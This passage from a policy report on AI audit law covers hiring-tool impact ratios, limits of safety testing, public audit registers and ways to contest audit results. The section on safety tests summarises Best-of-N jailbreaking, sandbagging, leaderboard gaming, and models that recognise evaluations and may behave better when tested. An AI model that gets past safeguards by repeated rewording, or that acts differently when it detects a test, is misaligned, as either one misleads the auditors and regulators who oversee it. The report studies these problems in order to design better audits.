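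A minimum number of people would be a better threshold for leaving out a ratio than a minimum share of the sample. For smaller groups, the auditor could still publish the counts, and combine several years' data until there was enough to calculate a ratio. To deal with the lucky-group problem, the law could require the auditor to compare each group with all other applicants combined, or to adjust the significance test for the number of comparisons.

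The statute should also attach a consequence to each kind of result:

| | Chance is an unlikely explanation | Chance could explain the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio below 0.80 | The employer must justify the tool or change it | Inconclusive: the employer must collect more data and have the tool retested |
| Ratio of 0.80 or above | The auditor must assess whether the gap matters in practice | No disparity found, with the interval stated |

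The larger employer would fall in the bottom-left cell and have to account for the 500 women. The smaller one would fall in the bottom-right cell, but it could not advertise its result as proof of fairness because its interval runs from 0.53 to 1.20. A legislature might prefer a figure other than 0.80, which has no special scientific basis. The advantage of this design is that the figure prompts further inquiry instead of settling the matter.

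There is also a legal reason to use the ratio as a trigger rather than a pass mark. An employer that had to reach 0.80 could do so by adding points to women's scores, but the federal Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores by race or sex. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a formal opinion that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued to the EEOC in June 2026, goes much further. It argues that liability based on unequal outcomes alone pushes employers towards race-based decisions and is unconstitutional. The opinion is not a court ruling, and it accepts that statistics can be evidence of intentional discrimination. But a state that made an impact ratio a mandatory target would invite a challenge on these grounds, while a duty to measure, publish and explain the ratio looks easier to defend.

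### When a failure rate is the wrong measure

A selection rate is the right measure for a hiring audit because every applicant matters and the harm is spread across them. In audits of frontier developers, the most serious harms might come from a single failure, so a good average can be falsely reassuring.

Suppose an auditor sends a model 300 independent requests for help with a biological weapon, and the safeguards block all of them. The observed failure rate is zero, but the auditor can conclude only that the true rate is probably below about 1%, because a model that failed 1% of the time would still pass all 300 tests about once in 20 attempts. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate after a run of clean tests is three divided by the number of tests. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in a million, the auditor would need about three million tests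 without a failure.

That calculation assumes the tests are independent. If the 300 requests were ten requests, each reworded 30 times, and the rewording did not affect the model's behavior, the auditor would have only ten independent results, and the upper bound would be about 26%. A report that gives the number of requests but not how the auditor produced them can therefore make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

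A larger sample also doesn't help if it comes from the wrong population. The bound applies to requests like those in the test, but attackers search for requests that nobody tested. In the earlier example, the developer claimed to block 99% of dangerous requests, and its safeguards stopped 1,990 of the auditor's 2,000 attempts. If one of the ten that got through worked reliably, an attacker would need only that one and could share it with thousands of people.

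For deliberate misuse, measuring how much effort an attack takes would be more informative. An auditor might report that two specialists needed 40 hours to get past the safeguards, or that they had not succeeded after 200. Either figure would indicate how difficult an attack is, though not the probability of catastrophe.

### How hard the tester tried

The result of a safety test depends on the tester as well as the model. If an attack on a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of working each time, a tester who tries it ten times has about a 1% chance of at least one success. That chance rises to 63% with 1,000 tries, and success is almost certain with 5,000.

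Real models show a similar pattern. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made small random changes to harmful requests, such as capitalizing different letters, and kept trying until the model complied. With up to 10,000 attempts per request, they succeeded on 89% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o and 78% of those to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A regulator who saw the results of only one attempt per request would have judged both models very differently.

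The results of capability tests depend just as much on how the test is run, as fine-tuning showed in the British sandbagging exercise. A threshold such as "scores below 50% on the test" is almost meaningless unless the law or standard also fixes how many attempts the tester gets, how long they work, which tools the model can use, and whether they may fine-tune it. Developers have a reason to keep testing weak, since a weak test makes a model look safer.

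No fixed level of effort guarantees that auditors will find a model's maximum score, because a cleverer tester might always do better. Auditors can at least report how the score changed as they tried harder. If it was still rising when time ran out, readers should treat the final score as a minimum. If it levelled off after the first week and three different methods gave the same answer, it is probably near the model's limit.

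### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. A typing test, for example, is a valid measure of typing speed but a poor measure of whether someone will be a good manager. Employment testing has used the idea of construct validity for decades. The 1978 Guidelines, as quoted by the Office of Legal Counsel, require data showing that a procedure measures "identifiable characteristics" that are important for doing the job well.

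The impact ratio is a limited measure of fairness. Suppose 300 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women are qualified for a job. A hiring tool selects exactly the 300 qualified men but picks 300 women at random. The ratio is a perfect 1.00, yet about 210 of the 300 qualified women are passed over for unqualified women. To detect this, an auditor needs to know who was qualified, which selection rates don't show. Raghavan and Kim argue that auditors who test a tool during development should use the extra information available then and combine selection-rate comparisons with other measures.

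What a test measures can be even further from what its name suggests in frontier AI. A multiple-choice virology exam might measure whether a model knows facts about viruses, but auditors need to know whether it could help an amateur make one. That also depends on whether the model can spot mistakes in a photograph of an experiment, explain a technique that textbooks leave out, and keep a discouraged user going for months. A model could score well on the exam and be of little practical help. It could also score badly because it had learned to refuse the questions, and be dangerous once someone removed the refusals.

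Few available tests come with good evidence of validity. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Many were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, but did not define it clearly. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists the lack of standard tools and metrics among the main obstacles to AI audits. If a legislature wrote one of today's benchmarks into law, it would often give legal force to a score whose meaning is uncertain.

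Auditors can assess a test's validity by checking whether it agrees with other tests of the same ability, whether a model's score predicts how much the model helps real people with a harmless version of the task, and whether the score falls when they reword the questions so that the model can't rely on memorised answers. These studies take time and money, and each covers only a particular use. But without any such study, there is little justification for using a threshold to decide whether a developer may release a model.

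### Models that recognise a test

A newer threat to validity is that some models can tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect, while people scored 0.92.

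A model may recognise a test without behaving differently, but if its behaviour does change, the measured failure rate can be badly wrong. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real cases and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the auditor's tests, the auditor will measure a failure rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the real one. More tests of the same kind would make the auditor more confident in that figure without correcting it.

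Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), which describes the company's tests of that model, reports that Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing but declined to give a formal assessment. The model so often remarked that it was probably being tested that Apollo doubted it could learn much without substantial further experiments. Under a rule that counted only observed failures, the model would probably have passed. Apollo's decision not to give a verdict was more accurate, and a law should allow auditors to do the same.

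Auditors can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real usage records, or they can compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. With white-box access, they can try to suppress the model's internal signs of recognising a test and see whether its behaviour changes. They should report how often the model mentioned being tested, and treat that figure as a minimum, since a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

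### The case for fixing metrics in law

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to prescribe metrics. The first is that they make audits comparable. Comparability allowed Gerchick and colleagues to combine New York's audits, and the audits under the Digital Services Act largely lacked it.

A fixed metric is also easier to enforce. A regulator can prove that a platform missed a 48-hour deadline by counting the hours, but the platform could dispute the meaning of "timely" for years. Companies can use the same metric to check before an audit whether they comply, and small companies can do so without hiring experts to guess what an auditor might want.

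The strongest argument for having the legislature or regulator choose the metric may be that otherwise the auditor or the audited company will, and the company has an interest in the result. A mediocre public metric that anyone can criticise is often better than a private one that the company picked after seeing its scores.

### The case against

When passing depends on a number, a company has a reason to improve that number in the easiest way available. Raghavan and Kim warn that this risk grows when developers use a fairness statistic as a target while building a tool, because they can then optimise for it directly. In the original hiring example, the tool selected 200 of 500 men and the ratio was 0.75. If the employer advertised the job more widely and attracted 50 more men whom the tool rejected, the men's rate would fall to 36% and the ratio would rise to 0.83, although no woman's chances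 would have improved. An employer could also pool jobs, as in the example of the two vacancies, or choose whichever form of scoring looks best at the median.

A company that tests many versions of an AI model and publishes only the best score will make the model look better than it is, even if each test is fair. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking, before it released Llama 4. Volkswagen went further by fitting its diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. An auditor can resist such tactics by keeping some tests secret, varying them from year to year and requiring the company to disclose every attempt.

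Fixed metrics also go out of date. A benchmark stops being useful once every new model scores close to 100%, or once the questions have leaked into training data. A statute may take years to amend, and in the meantime companies would keep spending money on a test that no longer distinguished safe models from dangerous ones. A metric can lose its legal basis too, as the EEOC's votes show.

The hardest objection to answer concerns harms that are difficult to count. New York's ratios cover sex and race but not disability or age. Disabilities vary so much that most groups would be tiny, and many applicants would rather not disclose one. A video interview tool might give poor scores to people who stammer without any ratio showing it. There is also no natural unit for a chatbot's effect on a user's judgement, or for a safety team's fear of contradicting its managers. If the law covers only what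 can be counted, companies will tend to focus their effort there.

These objections are stronger against pass marks than against measurement. A company gains less from gaming a ratio if the auditor must also explain how it arose, and an outdated benchmark does less harm if it is one piece of evidence among several. The arguments in favour are strongest for simple, stable quantities, such as a delay in hours or a selection rate, and weakest for frontier capabilities, where the tests change every few months and the results depend heavily on who runs them.

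### Which questions need a number

| Audit question | Metric or judgement | What the auditor should report |
|---|---|---|
| Does a hiring tool select groups at different rates? | Metric | Counts, rates, ratios and intervals for each job |
| Is the difference justified by the needs of the job? | Judgement, using metrics | Evidence that scores predict performance, and the alternatives considered |
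| Does a platform answer complaints on time? | Metric | The share that were late, with any serious cases described separately |
| Did a developer run every test it had promised? | Count, then judgement | Each missing test and why it did or did not matter |
| Could a determined attacker defeat the safeguards? | Judgement, using measured effort | The testers' skills, hours, attempts and successes |
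| Is the risk of catastrophe from a model low? | Judgement | The argument, the evidence on both sides and what would change the conclusion |

A legislature can require a metric when people agree on what to count, the auditor can observe it often enough, and a higher or lower number nearly always means the same thing. Selection rates and delays meet these conditions. The probability that a model will cause a catastrophe does not, because there is no series of past catastrophes to estimate it from. Any estimate would rest on judgement, and a precise number would only obscure that.

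The law could constrain auditors' judgement by requiring them to set out the question, the evidence they considered, the explanations they rejected and any disagreement within the team. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is a useful example because it tied its conclusion to the models' limited capabilities. Readers can therefore see that the conclusion might not hold for a more capable model, which they could not have learned from a score.

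Brundage and colleagues recommend setting pass criteria in advance, and auditors can do this for judgements too. Before testing a model's safeguards, for example, an auditor could record that one reliable method of obtaining dangerous instructions would rule out a favourable opinion, however many other attempts failed. A second auditor could then challenge the opinion on specific, checkable grounds, either by disputing that standard or by finding a method the first auditor had missed.

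## Public registers of auditors, systems and audit reports

A second auditor can challenge the first one's judgement only if they can find and read the report. Lawmakers often promise a "public register" for this purpose, but the phrase can mean three things. A register of auditors lists who may carry out audits. A register of AI systems lists the systems in use or on sale, with their suppliers and purposes. A register of audit reports is a central, searchable collection of audit results.

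An applicant rejected by the hiring tool in the earlier example could use a register of auditors to check that the audit firm was properly registered, and a register of systems to find out what the tool was for. She would need a register of audit reports to learn that the tool's impact ratio was 0.75.

| Law | Auditors | AI systems | Audit reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | No register | No register | No register; employers post summaries on their own sites |
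| Illinois SB 315 | No register | No register of systems, but a public list of large frontier developers | No register; developers post a summary and a redacted report |
| California AB 1405 | Register from 2029 | No register | No register |
| EU Digital Services Act (DSA) | No register | Public list of the largest platforms and search engines | No register; platforms publish their own reports |
| EU AI Act | Public list of notified bodies | EU database of high-risk systems | No register; the database holds certificates, not reports |

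As of December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to run a central, searchable register of AI audit reports. In New York, NYCLU, the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, built a public repository of hiring audits because they were hard to find.

Registers of systems are much more common. The OECD's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024) mapped 83 repositories of algorithms used by public bodies around the world. These registers often depend on what each body chooses to report, which is their main weakness. New York City publishes an annual list of its agencies' algorithmic tools, and the March 2026 edition was the longest yet. But according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), state auditors criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools. The list may have grown because agencies are reporting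 more fully or just because they are using more AI.

### The EU AI Act's database

Supporters of AI registers often cite the EU's database as a model. *Towards an AI Accountability Policy* (2023) does so in proposing a public registry of AI systems. Articles 49 and 71 of the AI Act set up the EU database. Providers must register themselves and their systems before selling most kinds of high-risk system listed in Annex III, including CV-sorting tools. Each entry describes the system's purpose and, briefly, its data and logic. It also shows whether the system is still on the market and includes the provider's declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. If a notified body has issued a certificate, the entry includes a copy, with its number and expiry date.

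A certificate shows that a system passed an assessment, but not how narrowly it passed or what the assessor tested. Most hiring tools won't have one, because their providers assess the tools themselves. A rejected applicant could therefore learn from the database that the provider considers its tool compliant, but not how often the tool selects women. She also couldn't learn whether a private employer uses the tool, since only public bodies have to register their use of high-risk systems. Entries on systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public.

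Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a provider that considers its Annex III system exempt from the high-risk rules must still register it in the database and summarise its reasons. Outsiders can then dispute a claimed exemption instead of guessing why an entry is missing. New York's law badly needs a similar requirement. The duties for hiring tools don't begin until December 2027, so job applicants won't benefit soon.

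### What companies have to publish

New York employers must post a summary of the audit's results and the date they started using the tool. They may do this by linking to another site, and must keep the summary up for at least six months after they last use the tool. They can then delete it, although a rejected applicant might still be preparing a discrimination claim.

In Illinois, the developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, and a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report. It must also send the redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer writes the summary, subject to the Act's ban on misleading statements. The Act sets no minimum time for keeping either document online.

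The 30 days start when the developer receives the report, and the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. If a developer hired its first auditor on 1 December 2028 and the work took nine months, the public might not see the report until the end of September 2029, 21 months after the audit duty began. Until then, outsiders could not be confident that the report was late.

Under Article 42 of the DSA, a platform must send its audit report to the European Commission and its national regulator as soon as the report is complete, and publish it within three months of receiving it. Each company publishes on its own site, so anyone comparing platforms has to gather the reports first.

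### The case for a central register

The argument for a central register is that people could find audit results, compare them over time, notice missing audits and use what they learned.

New York provides strong evidence that audit results are hard to find without a public register. Gerchick and colleagues searched careers pages, privacy policies and individual job advertisements. They often found reports by "snowball searching", in which one audit on an auditor's site led them to others by the same firm. The reports came as PDFs, slide presentations and web pages, so the team had to copy some figures by hand.

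A cheaper remedy would be to have every company list its audits at a standard address on its own website. *Automated Discovery Of Audit Reports (audits.json)*, a draft technical standard by Gillmor and Gerchick from December 2025, proposes a small index file that would link each business operation, such as a job advertisement, to the law that applies and the audits that cover it. The file would give each audit's title and date, with links to the documents. Software could then collect reports from thousands of companies by checking one address on each site.

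The draft includes sample wording for a statute. Gillmor and Gerchick acknowledge that the index doesn't identify which website belongs to which company, wouldn't help a casual visitor find a report, and wouldn't stop a company from deleting or replacing a report at any time. The index would therefore work better as a source for a central register than as a substitute for one.

Comparing results over time requires keeping old audits. Several employers or auditors erased their 2023 audit by posting the 2024 one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues had to drop one report from their dataset because it disappeared before they had properly saved it. They also couldn't identify the job in 62% of audits, or the date the employer first used the tool in 86%. Without a version number, they often couldn't tell whether a changed ratio meant the tool had changed.

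A register with required fields could prevent many of these gaps and some mistakes. Under the city's formula, an impact ratio can't exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Some reports gave selection rates that didn't match their own counts. An online form that calculated the rates and ratios from the counts would avoid both problems.

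To know which audit reports are missing, a regulator needs a list of those required to have an audit as well as a collection of the reports. Putting all New York's reports in one place would rule out the possibility that an employer had posted its report somewhere obscure. But without the list, the regulator couldn't tell whether an employer with no report there was exempt or had withheld a bad result.

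Illinois will have part of such a list. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state agency before they develop or operate a frontier model there, and the Illinois General Assembly requires the agency to publish the names of those that file. Only a few companies are likely to qualify as large frontier developers. The agency could link to each company's audit report beside its name at little cost, and a blank space would show that a report was missing.

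The weakest claim is that affected people would use the results. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concluded that job seekers can't be expected to find or use New York's notices and audits. A register would make them easier to find, but few job seekers would check a table of ratios before applying. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests a plain-language summary with a named contact. Its model is the British government's records of its own algorithms, which give a short description first and the technical details second.

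Even then, most readers would probably be unions, journalists, lawyers, researchers and regulators, who could still find the register valuable. *Null Compliance* points out that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission would normally see these hiring statistics only when pursuing a complaint.

### Registers in other fields

Company filings provide the best evidence that central online access matters. American companies had long filed their accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission, but before the 1990s people mostly had to read them on paper. Between 1993 and 1996 the Commission moved companies in stages to EDGAR, its online database. Gao and Huang (2020) used the staggered timing to measure the effect of making the same kinds of document easier to get, and found that individual investors' trades became better predictors of later share returns.

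This didn't require many readers. Loughran and McDonald (2017) found from EDGAR's request records that investors requested the average company's annual report only about 28 times on the day of filing and the day after. But investors have money at stake and professional analysts working for them. Rejected job applicants have much less help, so a register of hiring audits might depend on a few charities and university teams.

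The closest model for AI audits may be the Federal Audit Clearinghouse, which Gerchick and colleagues mention as a similar register. State and local governments, universities and charities that spend at least $1 million a year in federal grants must have an audit and submit it to the Clearinghouse. They also fill in a standard form, so users can search by organisation or type of finding. The deadline is 30 days after the organisation receives the auditor's report or nine months after the end of the audited period, whichever comes first. A similar deadline would stop an Illinois developer from delaying publication by hiring its auditor late. The Clearinghouse must follow up with organisations it knows have failed to submit.

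Listing audits in advance can reveal that companies are ignoring a rule to publish them, but someone still has to enforce the rule, as clinical trials show. Many sponsors of drug trials have to register a trial on ClinicalTrials.gov when it starts and post its results within a year of its main completion date. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) could therefore count missing results, which nobody can do for New York's audits. Of 4,209 trials with results due, 64% had results posted and 41% had them posted on time. American regulators could fine sponsors for late results but had not yet done so.

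Since 2017, accounting firms have had to file a form naming the partner in charge of each audit of a US public company. Anyone can search the resulting database for a partner's other clients. The evidence that naming partners improves audits is mixed. Carcello and Li (2013) found that audit quality and fees both rose after the UK required partners to sign their reports. Cunningham and colleagues (2019) found no clear improvement from the American disclosure rule.

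Naming auditors could be more useful in AI audits, where nobody yet inspects most auditors. One New York auditor published verdicts on whether tools had "passed" its tests, even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. A register searchable by auditor would make this pattern easy to find.

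The EU's medical-device rules show how to write for two audiences. Makers of implants and other high-risk devices must produce a summary of safety and clinical performance, with a part for patients where relevant, and a notified body must validate it. The public is meant to find these summaries in EUDAMED, a central database. The EU planned to have it running in 2020, but companies did not have to use its first modules until May 2026. A legislature that wants a central register should therefore require companies to publish their summaries on their own sites until the register works.

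### Objections to a central register

Companies may object that a register would expose trade secrets. This is a good reason to allow redactions, but a weak objection where companies already have to publish the documents, as in Illinois and the EU, because the register could hold the same redacted reports. Competitors might learn slightly more by searching many reports at once, but they can afford to collect the reports themselves anyway.

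A public report could also help attackers. If an auditor describes a way past a model's safeguards, the description should stay out of the register at least until the developer has fixed the problem. The register could still record that the auditor found a serious weakness, when the auditor told the developer and whether a fix exists. Some methods, such as those for obtaining help with biological weapons, may need to stay secret permanently because they could work on other models.

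The most serious objection is that auditors and companies will be less candid if everyone can read the result. Some evidence supports this. A person with experience at a hiring-tool vendor told the Ada Lovelace Institute that "everybody is scared about putting anything out that's below point eight", because it could lead to a lawsuit. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers conduct a "privileged review" of their bias audits, which could help keep the lawyers' criticisms out of court. A central register might lead more companies to discuss their problems only in private.

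The board that inspects American auditors publishes faults it finds in individual audits, but keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes them within 12 months. An AI law could make a similar compromise by keeping an auditor's advice on improving a safety team private for a year. Keeping failures to comply private would be a mistake, since readers most need to know about those. Requiring auditors to publish specific facts, such as counts and missed tests, would leave them less room to soften the result.

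Some companies will fill a register with boilerplate, as critics may expect, but collecting reports in one place makes repetition easier to spot. Gerchick and colleagues found "silent duplicates", their term for different employers' reports that contain many identical figures. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies posted reports on HireVue's tools that seemed likely to include results from the same analyses. This may have been legal, because the city allows pooled data, but nobody could have noticed it from one report alone.

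### Who decides what to redact

In both Illinois and the EU, the audited company decides which passages to remove. The laws differ in who can check its decisions.

| | Illinois SB 315 | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted reasons | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or compliance with another law | Confidential information, security of the service, public security, or harm to users |
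| Explanation | In the published report, as far as those concerns allow | In a statement to the regulators |
| Who must receive the full report | No public body | The Commission and the national regulator |

Suppose an auditor reports that managers released a model before staff had finished testing whether it could help make biological weapons, and the report also describes the test. The developer could reasonably remove the description, but it might remove the whole passage and label it "details of a biological-weapons test, withheld for public safety". Readers would then not know that the model was released before testing was finished.

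That redaction would probably break the Illinois law, which permits only "necessary" redactions. The attorney general can seek a penalty for failure to publish a compliant document, but would first have to suspect that the label was misleading. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Under the DSA, the Commission would have the full text and could compare it with the published version.

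Unlike the DSA, the Illinois law requires the developer to publicly describe and justify each redaction in the published report. Legislators could combine the two approaches by requiring that the regulator receive the full report and the public receive the reasons for each redaction.

Illinois also exempts unredacted audit reports held by the two state offices from its Freedom of Information Act, along with any of the auditor's working papers, notes and related materials that reach those offices. The exemption sensibly prevents competitors from obtaining a developer's secrets through a request to the state. But it would be easier to justify if the state were entitled to the reports, which it may never receive. The exemption also has no end date, so it would still apply after a model had become obsolete and its secrets worthless.

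A better rule would list what a company may never redact: the auditor's conclusion, the existence and general nature of each material failure, any conflicts of interest, and any refusal of access. The auditor should also be free to say whether the redactions make the public version misleading. METR had a similar freedom at Anthropic.

### A specimen record

The record below describes a fictional audit of the hiring tool from the earlier example. Under the assumed city law, an employer must justify or change a tool with an impact ratio below 0.80, unless chance could explain the difference.

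| Field | Entry | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Record | No. 2027-0412, version 2; opened on 1 January 2027, when the employer declared the tool | An open record with no report shows that an audit is pending or overdue |
| Employer | Northgate Grocers, with its company number | Distinguishes companies with similar names |
| Tool | SiftRight CV Score, version 4.2; first used on 5 May 2026 | Shows whether two audits cover the same software |
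| Use | Store assistants; only applicants scoring 70 or more get an interview | Ties the result to a real job and cut-off |
| Auditor | Calder Audit and its lead auditor, with registration numbers | Lets readers find the auditor's other reports |
| Independence | The employer chose and paid the auditor; its fees were 6% of the firm's revenue | Discloses financial dependence |
| Data | All applications from 1 January to 30 June 2027, from this employer only | Reveals pooled or artificial data |
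| Access | Full applicant records; the vendor refused a request for training data | Shows what the auditor could not check |
| Result by sex | Selected: 200 of 500 men (40%) and 150 of 500 women (30%); ratio 0.75, 95% interval 0.63 to 0.89 | Lets readers repeat the calculation |
| Missing data | Sex unknown for 40 other applicants, 12 of them selected; the ratio could be as low as 0.69 | Shows whether gaps could change the result |
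| Other groups | Attached data file with counts by race or ethnicity, and by race or ethnicity and sex combined | Lets software compare many audits |
| Conclusion | Ratio below 0.80, with reasonable assurance; the auditor did not examine whether scores predict job performance | States the finding and its limits |
| Plain summary | "The tool selected women three-quarters as often as men. Chance is an unlikely explanation. This does not by itself prove unlawful discrimination." | Serves readers without statistical training |
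| Redactions | One passage, on how the tool weighs work experience, removed as a trade secret; the regulator has the full text | Lets readers judge what they are missing |
| Employer's response | Will justify or replace the cut-off by 30 November 2027 | Gives readers a promise to check |
| Dates | Report received on 20 August 2027 and published on 10 September; next report due by 20 August 2028 | Makes lateness visible |
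| Earlier audit | 2026 record: ratio 0.88, on pooled data from nine other employers | Preserves the history |
| Corrections | 4 October 2027: women assessed changed from 480 to 500, after the employer found 20 rejected applications it had left out; ratio changed from 0.78 to 0.75 | Explains why the figures changed |
| Disputes | 18 October 2027: an applicant alleges that the cut-off for evening jobs was 75; the employer denies it; the regulator has not yet decided | Warns readers that part of the record is contested |

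The regulator, not the employer, should control the last two fields. It should keep version 1 available beside version 2, because someone may already have relied on the ratio of 0.78. After deciding a dispute, the regulator should keep it on the record with the outcome and reasons. The public entry would omit the applicant's name to protect her.

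## Contesting an audit result and acting on it

Marking an audit as disputed on a public register helps readers only if somebody then works out who is right. Most of the laws discussed so far specify little about how to do this, and people contest audits for different reasons. A company may want to overturn an adverse finding, or a rejected applicant a favourable one. Someone may accuse the auditor of misconduct or object to a redaction. A person harmed by a product that passed its audit may want compensation from the auditor.

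| Dispute | Who may bring it | Before whom | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse finding | The provider, under the EU AI Act; Illinois has no procedure | Under the AI Act, a body the Act does not name | Records showing that the auditor got a fact or a requirement wrong | A restored certificate |
| Favourable finding | Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement | The national market surveillance authority | Usually the published summary and the person's own experience | An investigation and an order to fix the system, but no right to a new audit |
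| Auditor's misconduct | Any individual, in California from 2029 | The Government Operations Agency | Signs that the auditor broke the rules in AB 1405 | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
| Redaction | In Illinois, only the attorney general | A court | The published justification, compared with the full text | A civil penalty |
| Harm after a negligent audit | The injured person, if national or state law allows it | A civil court | Proof of the auditor's fault, the harm and the link between them | Damages |

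### When the company objects

The AI Act gives companies an express right of appeal when a notified body assesses their system. Under the European Commission's *Article 44*, a notified body that finds a system no longer meets the requirements must suspend, restrict or withdraw the system's certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons, and an appeal procedure "shall be available".

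The article doesn't specify who runs the procedure, how long it may take or whether the certificate stays valid in the meantime. An older EU product directive at least required member states to ensure that an appeal procedure existed, in its article on *Appeal against decisions of notified bodies*.

The ISO standards supply some of the missing detail. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier must have a documented appeals process, and the people who handle an appeal can't have carried out the audit or made the certification decision. The certifier must not discriminate against a client for appealing. But the certifier still hears appeals against its own decisions, and it may be tempted to give way to keep a client.

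Whether a certificate stays suspended during an appeal could matter more than who hears the appeal. Suppose a notified body suspends the certificate of a facial recognition system because it produces too many false matches, and the appeal takes six months. If filing an appeal automatically restores the certificate, the provider can keep selling a system that may lead to wrongful arrests. If it doesn't, the provider may lose six months of sales because of the auditor's mistake. Where other people bear the risk, the suspension should normally stand during the appeal, but the provider should get a quick hearing.

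### A rejected applicant who thinks the audit used the wrong data

People affected by an AI system are more likely to object that an audit was too lenient than to appeal against an adverse finding. The appeal procedure in Article 44 of the AI Act covers decisions on "conformity certificates issued" as well as refusals, but the article doesn't specify whether affected people may use it. Article 85 gives them a clearer route, since anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to the national market surveillance authority. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also requires certifiers to handle complaints about the companies they certify.

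New York's law shows how hard it would be to use such a right. Suppose a shop's scoring tool rejects a woman applying to be a cashier. The audit on the shop's website gives an impact ratio of 0.92 for women, based on 20,000 applications pooled from ten employers. She suspects women did much worse at this shop.

She can ask the shop in writing what type of data the tool collects and where the data comes from, and the shop must answer within 30 days. But the law gives her no right to see the records behind the audit. She can complain to the city, but the city has enforced the law weakly.

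Suppose the city does obtain the records. They show that the shop contributed 400 applications to the pool, and that the tool passed 80 of 200 men and 50 of 200 women. The shop's own ratio is 0.63, and the difference between the two pass rates is more than three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This disparity was not visible in the pooled ratio because the shop supplied only 2% of the data.

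The applicant's challenge to the audit would still fail, because the city's rule allows an employer to rely on pooled data if it contributed its own records, as this shop did. If the shop had used the tool before and contributed nothing, the audit would have broken the rule and the shop would need a new audit. She can't tell from the website which situation applies.

A better law could require her only to give one specific reason for doubting the audit, such as that it covers a different job or predates the current version of the tool. She would not have to prove what was in records that only the employer and the auditor hold. The employer would then have to show the regulator its counts, and the regulator could order the auditor to recalculate the ratio. This would usually take little work because the counts already exist.

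A corrected ratio would not get her the job or prove that the shop discriminated against her. For either, she would need a discrimination claim, and in New York she has 300 days from the rejection to file a federal charge. If the audit dispute took nine months, she would have about a month left. The regulator should therefore give her the shop's figures as soon as it has them, even before it decides whether the audit was valid.

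### Reporting an auditor's misconduct

California's AB 1405 addresses auditors' conduct but not the results of their audits. The text CalMatters reproduces requires the Government Operations Agency to set up an online mechanism by January 2029 through which individuals can report a registered auditor. The agency must keep each report for as long as the auditor stays registered, plus ten years, so it could notice patterns across reports. It may share reports with other state agencies for enforcement.

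The best evidence will often come from the auditor's own staff, who can see misconduct that an applicant can't, such as an analyst being told to invent a sample. Under AB 1405, auditors may not use employment contracts or any other means to stop their employees from reporting violations, and may not retaliate against those who do. The bill does not expressly give the same protection to the auditee's employees.

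The agency may investigate a report but doesn't have to, and the Act sets no deadline and gives the person who complained no right to hear the outcome. An auditor facing removal from the register must have a chance to "cure or contest" it. The agency's rules will need to distinguish problems an auditor can cure, such as an outdated registration, from those it probably can't, such as a fabricated result.

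Removal also leaves the auditor's earlier reports in circulation. If the agency removes a firm for inventing data in one audit, and the firm has audited 30 other companies, the Act does not require anyone to recheck those 30 audits or warn the people who relied on them. The agency could at least notify the audited companies and any regulator that received the reports.

Under the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission asks the member state to take corrective measures when a notified body no longer meets the requirements for its role. If the member state fails to do so, the Commission can itself suspend, restrict or withdraw the body's designation.

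### Challenging a redaction

Someone who objects to a redaction must do so without seeing the redacted text. In Illinois, they can compare the developer's published justification with the rest of the report and write to the attorney general if the justification looks implausible, but they can't go to court under the Act themselves.

American judges handle a similar problem in freedom-of-information cases by reading the withheld documents in private. A regulator could do the same with audit reports. If a developer redacted a passage as "details of a biological-weapons test" when it actually described a manager's decision to skip the test, the regulator could see this without technical staff or a public hearing. The regulator would then either order the developer to publish the passage or confirm that the redaction was justified. An order to publish would be more useful than a fine, which would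 leave the passage hidden.

### Suing the auditor: the breast-implant cases

European courts have heard cases for more than a decade on whether an auditor owes anything to the public. A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), made breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, was the notified body that assessed PIP's quality system from 1997 to 2010. PIP became insolvent after French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, so many women sought compensation from TÜV.

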